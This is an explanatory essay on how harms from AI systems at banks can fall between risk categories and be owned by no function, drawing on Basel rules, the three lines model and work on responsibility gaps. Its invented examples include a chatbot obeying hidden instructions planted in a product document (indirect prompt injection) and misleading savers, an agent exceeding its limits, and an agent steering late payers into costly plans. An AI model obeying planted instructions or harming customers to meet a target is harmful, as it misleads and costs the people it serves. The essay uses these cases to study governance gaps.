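# AI harms that fall between risk categories and end up with no owner

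## Risk categories and the functions that own them

Large organisations sort the things that can go wrong into categories and give each category to a team. A bank usually has one team for errors in its statistical models, another for attacks on its computers and another for the suppliers it depends on. This works well enough when each problem fits only one category. It works less well for AI, because a single failure of an AI system can involve a model, a supplier, a computer network and a mistreated customer at once, or can fit none of the definitions closely enough for any team to take it on.

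A risk taxonomy is the list of categories into which an organisation or authority sorts its risks or incidents, and the rules for sorting them. A function is a permanent unit with assigned responsibilities, such as information security, compliance or vendor management. The owner of a risk or an incident is the function or person who must act on it and answer for the result. An ownership gap is a harmful incident that no function has a duty to act on, either because none accepts it or because several could and no rule determines which one should. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, though definitions differ on whether near misses count.

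Most of the detail below comes from banking, because bank supervisors expect banks to write down their risk categories and who owns each one. Other firms have similar teams, often under other names, but few work from public rules as detailed as those for banks.

### Five categories

Operational risk is the widest of the five categories. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, defines it in its guidelines chapter *Operational risk* (2026) as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people or systems, or from events outside the bank. An ordinary example is a clerk paying the same invoice twice. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. A central operational risk team usually owns the category.

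Model risk concerns decisions that rest on a faulty or misused calculation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, and limits the term "model" to complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A model risk team, independent enough of the builders to criticise their work, usually owns this risk. For example, a lender suffers a model failure if it scores mortgage applicants with a formula fitted to boom years and so lends too freely just before a recession. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic from its definition of a model, so a loss caused by a spreadsheet that adds up a column wrongly would normally go to operational risk.

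TechTarget's *What is conduct risk?* defines conduct risk as the risk that a firm's own behaviour harms its customers, other stakeholders or the integrity of markets. The compliance function usually owns it. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Deutsche Bank £227 million for manipulating LIBOR and EURIBOR, two benchmark interest rates. According to *Reducing conduct of business risks in EU banking* (2015), the fine was so large because the bank had repeatedly misled the regulator during the investigation. Definitions of conduct risk differ on who is harmed. In 2014 the European Banking Authority defined it as the risk of losses to the institution itself from the inappropriate supply of financial services, and classified it as part of legal risk, which is part of operational risk.

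The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, defines cyber risk in its glossary, the *Cyber Lexicon* (2023), as the combination of the probability of cyber incidents and their impact. The information security function usually owns this category. A cyber incident is an event that damages the security of an information system or the information in it, whether or not it is malicious. Ransomware that locks a bank out of its customer records is the familiar case, but an engineer who exposes the same records by accident has also caused a cyber incident. The FSB heard mixed views on whether to include non-malicious events and chose the broader meaning because most financial authorities already used it.

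Third-party risk arises from a firm's reliance on outside suppliers. A typical example is a payroll company whose systems fail on the last day of the month. A vendor management team, often close to procurement, usually owns this risk. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) extend the category to services that a bank buys from companies in its own group and to its suppliers' suppliers, with whom it has no direct relationship.

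These definitions overlap because each uses a different criterion. Model risk is defined by the tool that failed, third-party risk by who supplied it, cyber risk by what happened to the information, and conduct risk by how the firm behaved. One event can meet all four definitions, and operational risk is broad enough to include most of them. ORX, a membership body for operational risk managers in finance, includes conduct, cyber and third-party risk in its taxonomy of operational risk events. The Basel Committee suggests that banks mark which of their operational exposures are also legal, conduct, model or technology risks. In many banks, then, the operational risk team records losses by event type (what happened), while the specialist teams have the expertise.

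### Who takes the risk and who oversees it

The three lines model is the usual way to define what a function must do about a risk category it "holds". It divides a firm into business units that take risks, functions that oversee them, and internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, published it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and later dropped "defense" from the title. The current text is one of the IIA's *Statements of Position* (July 2026). The Basel Committee expects banks to apply the model to every kind of operational risk, but outside regulated finance it is mostly a convention.

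For the mortgage formula, the lending unit is the first line. Its managers decided to use the formula and set the minimum score for a loan, and the unit earns the interest and bears the bad debts. The model risk team, the second line, examines the formula before the lenders rely on it, disputes its assumptions and presses for changes, but grants no mortgages. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the model risk team does its work properly. According to the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators, auditors would generally not repeat the team's validation.

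So the business unit owns the risk, and the specialist function owns the rules and the duty to challenge. The IIA stated in its earlier position paper that first-line managers remain responsible for managing risk even where the law requires second-line chiefs to report to the board. In everyday speech, people confuse the two kinds of ownership. They say "that belongs to model risk" about an incident that belongs to the lending unit on the organisation chart, and the model risk team may correctly reply that it only reviews.

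The boundary between the lines can also be hard to find. The same IIA paper allows a team, or even one person, to hold both kinds of role. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the governance writer Norman Marks prefers the 2026 wording to the older versions. But he objects that it now fits almost anyone who offers expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, and that the IIA no longer gives examples. One of the hard cases he raises is information security, whose staff do first-line work when they design and run controls and second-line work when they advise and challenge everyone else.

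Michael Hsu, who headed the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency until February 2025, raised a similar question about AI in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). He asked who is the first line and who is the second when a bank adopts an AI coding tool to help rewrite its old software. Hsu left the question open. It is hard to answer because the technology department uses the tool and may also be the only department able to judge it. Neither Marks nor Hsu offers evidence of how often firms get this wrong. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the updated statement addresses overlapping responsibilities, and that shared planning and reporting across the lines can help to find gaps.

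### Preventing, handling, learning

Ownership is also split over time between preventing the harm, handling the incident when prevention fails, and recording what happened and learning from it. Frequently no single function does all of this, though firms often speak of "the owner" as if one did.

Prevention means assessing a risk, putting controls in place and testing them. The Basel Committee gives this work to the business unit and has the operational risk team challenge the results. Handling means stopping the system, restoring the service, and telling and compensating the people affected. Cyber security has the most developed arrangements for handling. The FSB has standard definitions of an incident response team, which deals with incidents throughout their life cycle, and a response plan, which sets out instructions in advance. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators describe model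 risk work mainly as development, validation and monitoring, so a model risk team may be well equipped to prevent a failure but poorly equipped to deal with one outside working hours.

The Basel Committee describes learning as analysing each event for new risks, underlying causes and weak controls, then working out a response to prevent it from happening again. Banks often keep a dataset of material events, including near misses, for this purpose and use it when they reassess their controls. If nobody does this, the people in charge of prevention work from outdated information.

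One incident can have an owner for one of these duties and none for another. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service chatbot, which wrongly tells several hundred customers that they can reclaim a £20 fee. The complaints team apologises, pays each customer £20 and closes the cases. But nobody had been responsible for preventing the error by testing whether the chatbot's answers were true. Vendor management had checked the supplier's finances and security. The model risk team had decided not to assess the chatbot because it produced sentences rather than estimates. The contact centre had assumed that both teams had approved it.

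Nobody is responsible for learning from the episode either. Each payment is too small to record in the bank's loss ledger, and the complaints team files the cases under "fees", where they look like several hundred unrelated complaints. Six months later the bank extends the chatbot to mortgage enquiries. If anyone had asked whether the incident had an owner, staff would have truthfully said that the complaints team dealt with it.

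A model risk team may have carefully validated a credit formula, and the operational risk team may be ready to log any loss. But if the formula starts rejecting every applicant, there may be nobody on duty with the authority to switch it off.

### Problems that resemble an ownership gap

Cases like the chatbot are not necessarily failures of foresight. False answers are among the best-known failures of chatbots, yet a bank can enter them in its risk register without naming an owner. A fraud team, by contrast, takes on a new kind of scam the day it appears, even if nobody foresaw it, because its remit covers fraud by any method. The Basel Committee separates failures to identify a risk from failures to assign one in a footnote on taxonomies, where it says inconsistent terms may lead a bank to miss or miscategorise a risk, or to leave nobody responsible for assessing, monitoring and controlling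 it. The footnote cites no cases, so it is only an official opinion.

A legal dispute over liability is also separate from ownership. It concerns who must pay, and a court or a contract settles it between the firm, its supplier and the person harmed. Ownership concerns who inside the firm must act. The Basel Committee holds that a bank that uses a supplier keeps its full responsibility to customers and supervisors, but a bank can accept that it is answerable for its chatbot and still have no function with a duty to correct it. A bank and its supplier may also argue for years about the cost of a data leak that the security team contained in an afternoon. The legal department owns the claim it defends, but that doesn't make it the owner of the fault that led to the claim.

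The phrase "responsibility gap" is the most likely source of confusion, because philosophers use it for a problem about blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) starts from the traditional view that whoever makes or operates a machine is morally and legally responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this view does not fit learning machines, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict how the machines will behave, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could not predict. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument in terms of both complexity and control: the less people can directly control or intervene in what a technology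 does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a gap exists. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter on the question, names Matthias and Robert Sparrow as the leading philosophers who think it does, and illustrates their position with a self-driving car that hits someone. The weak point in their argument is probably the inference that people are blameless if they couldn't predict what the machine would do. Someone who releases a machine knowing that nobody can predict its behavior may deserve blame for that decision.

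An ownership gap does not depend on how that argument is resolved, because it concerns a duty that a firm can assign in advance, whether or not anyone is at fault. A hotel appoints a fire warden without assuming that the warden will start a fire or could foresee one. A firm could therefore close every ownership gap without solving Matthias's problem. It could also have an ownership gap where blame is easy to place, as when an employee knowingly feeds a chatbot false information and no function has the job of correcting its answers.

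The two problems overlap in one respect. An owner has to answer for the result as well as act, so someone a firm makes answerable for an unpredictable machine might object, as Matthias does, that this is unfair. The objection is strong if the owner must answer for everything the machine does. It is much weaker if the owner answers only for the work that came with the role, such as whether the tests took place and how quickly somebody turned the system off.

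## How a harm ends up with no owner

A function accepts an incident when the incident fits the function's definition of its own risk and is serious enough to reach its threshold. If no function accepts the incident, there is an ownership gap. If one accepts, that function is the owner. If two or more accept, the incident is an overlap, which is also a gap unless the firm has a rule for choosing between them, such as giving the lead to the function with the largest loss.

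In symbols, function f accepts incident i when i meets the definition D_f and s_f(i) ≥ T_f, where s_f(i) is the incident's severity as f measures it and T_f is f's threshold. Severity has a subscript because functions measure different things. Compliance may add up refunds to customers while information security adds up the cost of an investigation, so they can disagree about the size of an incident without either being wrong.

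Real firms are less mechanical than this, since managers use judgement and staff often help with problems outside their own responsibilities. The count can also differ between preventing harms, handling them and learning from them. For example, a security team may respond to every alarm but write up only the expensive ones.

### Definitions that leave an incident out

The simplest way for an incident to end up with no owner is to fall outside every definition. Falling outside one is rarely enough. Hsu's essay for the Systemic Risk Centre gives the example of AI coding tools such as Cursor, which may fall outside a bank's model risk management but still come under its rules for software and suppliers. If the model risk team declines such a tool, two other functions may still take responsibility for it.

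Suppose a bank's recruiters build an assistant to summarise job applications, and it leaves out applicants' explanations for career breaks. As a result, good candidates don't get interviews. The tool has no outside supplier, there has been no information security breach, and the assistant produces no numerical estimates. A compliance team that limits conduct risk to the sale of financial services, as the European Banking Authority did in 2014, will see no conduct risk. The bank hasn't lost any money, so the operational risk team has no loss to log. Each of these five reasons for a team not to take on the problem is defensible, even though the rejected applicants have been harmed.

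### A loss split between registers

An incident can also fit several definitions and still go unowned, if each function sees only part of it. The following example is invented.

A bank buys a customer-service chatbot that answers questions by reading a folder of product documents. An attacker slips in a tampered document containing hidden instructions for the chatbot, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The chatbot starts telling customers that they can close a fixed-term savings account early without a penalty. Some do, the bank charges them, they complain, and the bank refunds €12,000. Information security spends €18,000 finding and removing the document. Vendor management pays €15,000 in extra supplier-related costs. Each function keeps its own incident register, with a threshold of €20,000.

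| Function | Does the incident fit its definition? | Cost it counts | Does it accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance (conduct risk) | Yes, the bank misled customers | €12,000 | No, below €20,000 |
| Information security (cyber risk) | Yes, someone tampered with a document | €18,000 | No, below €20,000 |
| Vendor management (third-party risk) | Yes, the bank bought the chatbot | €15,000 | No, below €20,000 |
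| Model risk | No, the chatbot produces text and not estimates | None | No |

The bank has lost €45,000, more than twice the threshold, but the loss appears in none of the registers. With k registers that share a threshold T, any loss smaller than k × T can go unrecorded if each register's share is below T. A loss of almost €60,000 can go unrecorded across three registers, and one of almost €80,000 across four, so adding specialist functions can increase the size of the loss a bank may overlook. Basel rules on loss data also use a €20,000 threshold, but they require banks to group losses from the same event, which would catch this loss if somebody noticed that the three costs were related.

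Nobody may notice, because the three functions share no record. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of classification systems and their effects, describes a museum where dead birds meant different things to amateur bird-watchers and professional biologists. The two groups could still cooperate because both recognised each specimen as the same bird. In the invented bank, compliance has a batch of refunds, information security has a suspicious file and vendor management has some invoices. Without a shared incident number, these do not look like parts of the same incident.

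Changing the figures slightly shows the limits of the count. If the supplier-related costs had been €21,000, vendor management would have accepted the incident and the count would be one. But vendor management might have negotiated over the invoices and ignored how the document got into the folder. If all three functions had measured the full €45,000, all three would have accepted the incident, and the bank would have had an overlap. Better measurement would have removed the gap only if the bank also had a rule for choosing the owner.

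The philosophers Braham and van Hees draw a related distinction about moral responsibility. In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The recruitment assistant case resembles a void, and the chatbot case resembles fragmentation. Fragmentation is probably harder to detect from inside a firm, because every function can show that it did some work on the incident.

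### Contracts, and systems that do what they should

When a supplier is involved, the bank's staff and the supplier's staff may each think the other is responsible for a fault. Cloud computing's standard approach is the "shared responsibility model", which divides duties between the parties according to their arrangement. Hsu thinks a similar model for AI is worth considering, but doesn't settle how it would work. Duties would be awkward to divide in the case of the tampered document, because the supplier can point out that the document was in the bank's folder, and the bank can answer that a chatbot should not obey instructions it finds in a product leaflet. If the contract covers neither point, vendor management has no breach to pursue and may stop there, leaving no department responsible for supplying what the contract omitted.

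In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) examines a far larger case involving several companies. In 2010 an oil rig operated by BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Thompson recounts that a national commission traced the blowout to specific mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and that the crew did not know who was in command when the rig exploded. The contract boundaries were only part of the problem. The commission also found that many of the risky decisions had saved the companies time and money, and a single company under the same pressure might have made them too.

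Thompson uses the case to illustrate what he calls the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. He had set out the problem for government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He advises describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused "the environmental harm from the spill", but easier to name those who skipped a usual safety precaution. This helps an investigator who is looking for individual mistakes. At the invented bank, it would also keep the total hidden, because the total disappeared when the bank's functions described the incident narrowly, as refunds, a file and some invoices. Thompson accepts that an organisation can do more harm than can fairly be attributed to its members individually.

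A harm can also end up with no owner when the system has no fault. Many acceptance tests require a failure, such as a model error, a security breach or a broken contract. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) proposes categories for agentic AI, meaning AI systems that take actions through software as well as producing text. It classifies an event as "unauthorized execution" if an attacker redirected the agent, and as an "autonomous policy violation" if the agent exceeded its limits without outside manipulation. Harm done by an agent that stays within its limits fits neither category.

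Suppose a bank tells an agent to offer late payers whichever repayment plan they are most likely to accept. The agent offers long plans with small instalments, customers accept them, and many pay far more interest than they needed to. Testing would find no error in the agent, because it met its target and the mistake was the bank's choice of target. Compliance could accept the incident as a conduct problem if it looked at what happened to customers, but a compliance team that looks only for broken rules would find none.

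### The category called "other"

Most classification systems have a place for whatever fits nowhere else, with a label such as "none of the above" or "not elsewhere classified". *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) describes these residual categories as a way of discarding information that somebody considers irrelevant or outside the system's scope. An incident in such a category appears to have an owner because it has a file and a reference number, but it has no owner if no team is required to read the file.

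Star attributes the neglect to convenience. People put odd cases in a residual category so that they can concentrate on their main work, and after a while they stop examining what is there. Residual categories are common in private life as well. Bowker and Star counted seven among the folders on one of their own computers, including both "misc." and "misc. correspondence".

Rules that require a minimum number of cases can make the problem worse. The standard classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 residual categories, labelled "not elsewhere classified", and its designers put an occupation in one of them when too few people do it. Star points out that this rule puts the prime minister in a residual category, and that a similar rule for diseases would put rare cases of bubonic plague in one too. A firm that creates a new risk category only after many incidents of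 one kind will likewise put its first serious AI incidents in a residual category.

Star's most serious example is AIDS. An early name for the disease was "gay-related immune deficiency". Patients who did not fit that description, such as people who had received blood transfusions, remained "not elsewhere categorized" for several years. The name was one of several causes of the slow response to the disease, and Star gives at least as much weight to stigma and politics. The unclassified patients were evidence that the category was wrong, and a growing number of incidents filed under "other" may be evidence that a firm's risk categories are wrong too.

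Bowker and Star argue that everything falls into the residual, or "other", category of somebody's classification scheme, and that this category shapes the rest of the scheme. If they are right, a firm can't remove "other" by adding more categories and can only decide who reads the entries filed there. They based this view on classifications of diseases, nursing work and race, so applying it to risk registers is an analogy, though a fairly close one.

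### When several functions could act

An overlap might seem safer than a gap because more people are looking at the problem. Engineers often rely on this reasoning. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* gives the example of a car with two separate braking circuits. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. A third such circuit reduces the figure to one in a thousand.

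Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this reasoning can mislead when the backups are people. He was writing about proposals to station more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One of his reasons was "social shirking", in which people become less reliable because they believe that others will make up for it. Engineering theory overlooks this because brake circuits, unlike people in departments, are unaware of each other. When responsibilities overlap, compliance staff may see that information security has joined the call and assume that information security is leading, while information security staff assume the same about compliance. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) mentions a further effect, in which bystanders conclude that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks worried.

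NASA's Genesis spacecraft may be a real example. It crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the craft. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers. But the reviewers might instead have been thorough and all worked from the same misleading drawing.

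In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) raised the most useful objection to Sagan, that there was no public data on how strong the shirking effect is. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. When Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every addition, the force's effectiveness no longer collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force soon became almost perfectly effective.

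The arithmetic also shows how much shirking would make an overlap worse than a single owner. If n functions each act with probability e, independently of one another, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − e)^n. If a single owner would act 75% of the time, then under Sagan's assumption two functions would each act 60% of the time, and the chance that at least one acts would be 84%. Two functions do worse than one only if each acts less than 50% of the time, a drop of more than a third.

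That is a steep drop, but it may be more likely among functions than among guards. Guards know that guarding is their job, while staff in a function that overlaps with others can reasonably think the job is someone else's. The functions may not be independent either. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guard force, shirking made the force inefficient and worsened "common-mode errors", faults that disable every component at once. These errors were the reason adding guards backfired. The equivalent in a bank would be three functions that all rely on one incident report, which somebody has wrongly marked as resolved.

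Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. A firm could run a similar test by sending its departments a made-up incident and seeing who acts. The results would probably make the firm look better than it is, since people who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

Thompson finds overlap among the public bodies in the Gulf disaster too. Several agencies oversaw offshore drilling and none had overall authority, which he thinks probably contributed to the accident. He still thinks several agencies can share oversight if they consult regularly and have rules for which one takes priority in a conflict. He also addresses an excuse that people in an overlap are likely to use, that somebody else would have done the same. If the excuse is valid for one person, it is valid for all of them, and then nobody is responsible.

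### Do poor categories cause unmanaged harm?

These mechanisms support a more general argument, which has five premises:

1. Functions act on the incidents they accept and usually leave the rest.
2. Whether a function accepts an incident depends on its definition and its threshold.
3. Some AI incidents fail every function's test, or pass several when no rule picks the owner.
4. Nobody else in the firm has a duty to deal with those incidents.
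5. People are less likely to prevent, correct or learn from a harm when none of them has a duty to do so.

It follows that poor categories leave some harm unmanaged. The first premise is generally true, though conscientious people sometimes do work that isn't theirs. The second is the acceptance test. The invented examples show that the third is possible, but only real incidents can show whether it is common.

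Hsu describes two cases from finance which show that a bad category can hide a danger for years. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors and regulators treated everything with an AAA credit rating as low risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a complex security built from risky mortgages. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, banks sorted deposits in several ways, such as retail or wholesale, but the group that mattered in the run was uninsured depositors. These cases are weaker evidence that bad categories leave harms without an owner, because banks had people whose job was to manage credit risk and deposits, and those people misjudged the danger. A firm may also have poor categories because its managers do not take AI risk seriously, and in that case new categories alone would change little.

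The strongest objection is to the fourth premise. In Mims's summary of the 2026 statement, the three lines model says that the first line owns risk, so the business unit that uses a system always owns what goes wrong with it. On this view, the count should never be zero, and it reaches zero only by leaving out the business unit, which always has to accept the harm. The contact centre would have owned the chatbot incident from the start, and the missing element would have been oversight.

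Politano holds a version of this view for agentic AI, in which engineering and security own the technical causes, business lines own the resulting events, and senior management and the board limit how much risk the firm takes. Politano admits that nobody designed the three lines for such systems but thinks the structure still works. To address splitting, Politano proposes that the firm assign each incident a single primary event and record all of its material impacts. In one of Politano's hypothetical cases, which resembles the invented bank's, an attacker plants false information in a customer-support database, and the agent begins recommending a competitor's product. The primary event is "incorrect customer guidance", whatever the technical cause. If the invented bank had used this scheme properly, it would have had one €45,000 entry under a business unit's name.

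This objection is right that if a firm has named one unit as the owner of a chatbot, someone answers for what the chatbot does. The ownership gap is then narrower than the number of specialist functions suggests. But the rule works only if it identifies a particular unit. The savings, cards and mortgage departments may all use the same chatbot, which the technology department chose and the contact centre runs. "The business unit owns it" then leaves five candidates, and the overlap is between first-line units instead of second-line functions.

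Banks also disagree about which departments count as business units. The IIF (2020), a financial industry trade association, pointed out in its comments on a Basel draft that American banks put legal and compliance in the second line, while the draft put them in the first. Even when a rule assigns ownership, banks may do little to apply it. According to the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021), a 2014 review found that banks had not adequately implemented several of the principles.

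Even a clearly named owner needs information and power. The contact centre in the example would know about the complaints, and perhaps about the €12,000 in refunds. It might not see the €18,000 and €15,000 that other departments spent from their own budgets, and would then have little reason to regard the incident as serious. Under Politano's division, it would own the event but not the technical cause, and would need engineering or security to protect the folder from further tampering. Without a second line, nobody would challenge the contact centre's judgement of a tool that saves it money.

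The contact centre also cannot fix the arrangement that hid the loss. Its manager can correct a document and apologise to savers, but has no authority over the thresholds that three other departments use. Thompson argues that after a failure an organisation should make named people responsible for overseeing its structure and changing it or recommending changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. He calls this design responsibility, and he wants those people to be independent and well informed.

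## How operational losses are classified, and where AI incidents land

The €45,000 chatbot loss disappeared because three departments each kept their own register. Banks also keep a central record, the operational loss data set, which should include such a loss. It lists the amount, dates and other details of each loss. The main international rules for this data set are in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*. RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the total supervisors use to work out how much capital a bank must hold.

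The four causes in the Basel definition of operational risk (processes, people, systems and external events) cover nearly every way an AI system could cost a bank money. A faulty chatbot is a failed system, an employee's careless trust in it is a failure of people, and an attack on it is an external event. The definition also covers fines, punitive damages and private settlements. It excludes reputational harm, such as the business a bank loses when customers leave because its chatbot is widely mocked. Most AI losses therefore qualify as operational losses, but it is harder to choose a narrower category for them.

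### Seven event types

The Basel Committee sorts operational losses into seven event types. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Event type | What it covers | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Acts involving an insider that aim to defraud, take property or get around the law or company policy | An employee forges expense receipts with an image generator |
| External fraud | Similar acts by outsiders, including hacking and theft of information | A caller with a cloned voice persuades staff to release a payment |
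| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law, injury claims and discrimination | A screening tool marks down older applicants, and the bank settles their claims |
| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failures to meet a duty to clients, and flawed products | An AI adviser recommends unsuitable funds to pensioners |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism and vandalism | A flood destroys the servers that run the bank's models |
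| Business disruption and system failures | Failures of hardware, software, telecommunications or utilities | The bank's AI call-handling software crashes for a day |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed transactions and processes, and disputes with trading partners and suppliers | An AI agent pays the same invoice twice |

The list is more than twenty years old. The Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* (2003) has the same layout and many of the same examples as the current version. Since then, the Basel Committee has replaced its method for calculating capital but kept the event types.

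Two of the examples listed under the seven types concern models. "Model errors" come under clients, products and business practices, as a kind of product flaw, while "model / system misoperation" comes under execution. A loss caused by a credit formula could therefore fall under either type, depending on whether its designers or the staff who ran it made the mistake. If the software crashed, the loss would count as a system failure.

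How a bank classifies an incident can affect who hears about it. In *Operational Risk Management*, Moosa (2007) points out that banks can link event types to departments. But under the Basel rules on loss data, assigning a particular code to a loss does not oblige any department to act.

### Cause, event and impact

Risk managers often draw an incident as a bow tie, with its causes on the left, the event at the knot and its impacts on the right. In the chatbot case, the cause was that the chatbot followed instructions in a tampered document. The event was that the bank gave savers wrong information. The impacts were refunds, clean-up costs and annoyed customers.

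An event type describes only the event itself and leaves out its cause. Suppose a bank's savers get the same wrong answer about closing an account from three sources: a chatbot controlled by an attacker, a chatbot that made the answer up, and a new employee who misread the leaflet. The bank refunds €12,000 in each case. All three losses belong under "clients, products and business practices", although the bank needs to secure its documents against the attacker, test the second chatbot and train the employee. Anyone who counts losses by event type will see three client losses and no sign that two of them involved AI.

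Banks must also collect descriptive information about what caused each loss, but the Basel Committee lets them give less detail for smaller losses. A €45,000 loss might get a sentence or two. AI incidents are also hard to count from free text, because one person writes "chatbot", another "virtual assistant" and a third "vendor software".

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for banks in the EU, considered adding causes to its own taxonomy but rejected the idea. The EBA's *Final Report on the Mandates in the Operational Risk Loss Group* (2025) argues that event categories and flags already give enough detail to identify the main causes. That argument is reasonable for a cause that has a flag, such as a cyber-attack, but weak for AI, which has no flag on the EBA's list.

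Some of the Basel event types don't describe events. "Damage to physical assets" describes an impact, fraud depends on someone's intentions, and "vendors and suppliers", a subcategory of execution, describes who was involved. ORX's *Developing an industry risk taxonomy*, based on a survey of 44 large financial firms, reported a continuing debate over whether some themes are risks or are causes and impacts of other risks. Some firms avoided the question by using flags to mark these themes.

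### The threshold and the grouping rule

A loss event must go into the data set if it costs the bank at least €20,000 after recoveries. National supervisors can raise this threshold to €100,000 for banks whose business indicator, a measure of size taken from the accounts, is above €1 billion. Even the full €45,000 would fall below the higher threshold.

The bank adds up an event's costs over ten years before it applies the threshold. In one of the Basel Committee's examples, an event costs €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next. The bank must include the event in its loss data because the total, €23,000, exceeds the threshold.

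The grouping rule combines losses from different departments, just as losses from different years are combined. All losses with "a common underlying trigger or root cause" count as one event. The Basel Committee gives the example of a data breach after which many customers suffer fraud. The bank reimburses them and may also pay for new cards and credit monitoring, and all of this is one loss event. Similarly, in the chatbot case, one tampered document led to refunds, an investigation and supplier costs, so the bank should record one event.

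Grouping works only if departments pass on costs below the €20,000 threshold, so that somebody can add them up before comparing the total with the threshold. At the invented bank, each department compared only its own share and had nothing to report. The Basel Committee expects banks to share loss data across their businesses, to have a written grouping policy that the whole firm understands, and to have somebody independent check that staff follow it. A bank that did all this would probably find the chatbot loss. The invented bank, with its three unconnected registers, is breaking the rule, but a supervisor who looked only at its data set could not tell.

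Grouping might still not restore the full €45,000, because some of the costs may not count as operational losses:

- **Refunds (€12,000).** When a bank overbills a client through an operational failure and refunds the money in the same accounting period, there is no operational loss. The bank could argue that the penalties were overbilling. Against this, the penalties were correct under the terms of the accounts, and the refunds compensated savers for bad information.
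- **Security work (€18,000).** Outside investigators' fees count if they are directly linked to the event, and so do repairs that restore the earlier position. The position is less clear for the salaries of the bank's own security staff. Any improvement, such as a new filter for documents, does not count.
- **Supplier costs (€15,000).** Fees paid to suppliers count on the same condition, unless they bought an upgrade.

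If everything counts, the event's loss is €45,000. Excluding the refunds reduces it to €33,000. Excluding the security work as well reduces it to €15,000, and the event drops out of the data set. The grouping rule can therefore combine losses that were split between departments, but the accountants' decisions about what counts may still keep the event out of the data set.

The other hypothetical chatbot wrongly told customers that they could reclaim a £20 fee. Five hundred such payments come to £10,000, which is below the threshold even when counted as a single event under the rule.

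Banks have little financial reason to spend effort on losses of this size. The Basel formula compares 15 times a bank's average annual loss over ten years with a basic capital requirement, which is €270 million for a bank with a business indicator of €2 billion. A €45,000 loss adds €4,500 to the average, and so €67,500 to the figure in the formula. In the EU, past losses do not affect the capital requirement, though banks with a business indicator of €750 million or more generally still have to record them.

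### Losses that belong to two risk types

ORX's *Op Risk Insurance Risk Boundary Report* (2016) defines a boundary event as an operational risk event that triggers a consequence, such as a financial loss, in another risk category. For example, a customer uses forged payslips to get a loan and never repays it. The forgery is external fraud, an operational risk, but the bank's loss on the unpaid loan falls under credit risk.

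Under the Basel rules, a bank leaves an operational loss related to credit risk out of its operational data set if the loss is already part of its risk-weighted assets for credit risk. Otherwise, the bank includes it. An operational loss related to market risk always counts as operational. For example, if a trader types an extra zero and loses €2 million when the price moves, the loss is operational.

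These rules are a working precedent for AI incidents that fit two risk categories. The credit rule depends on a fact that an accountant can check, and the bank knows the rule before anything goes wrong, so nobody has to decide which team was most at fault or which category describes the incident best. A bank could write a similar rule for ownership, such as having compliance lead whenever customers lose money. Compliance would then have led on the tampered document incident, even though its share of the cost was the smallest.

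The boundary rules are a limited precedent. They stop a bank from counting the same loss twice in its capital, so they allocate an amount of money without giving anyone a duty. They also assume that every loss fits at least one risk type, so they would not help with an incident that fits no definition.

The credit rule can be confusing even for financial losses. Carrivick reported in *ORX Response to EBA consultation on establishing an operational risk taxonomy* that several banks saw no use for a label on operational losses that relate to credit but fall outside the credit calculation. They said every credit fraud ends in a default, which the credit calculation already includes.

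The credit rule can also hide AI failures. Suppose an AI model approves loans to people who cannot repay them, and the bank loses €5 million. If the defaults go into the credit calculation in the usual way, the operational data set will not include them. An analyst who searched it for AI failures would miss this loss, even though they would find the much smaller €45,000 chatbot failure.

### Newer taxonomies

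Banks began moving away from the Basel types long before chatbots were common. In ORX's survey of 44 firms, 90% already used more than the Basel types, and the more developed taxonomies had about twice as many top-level categories.

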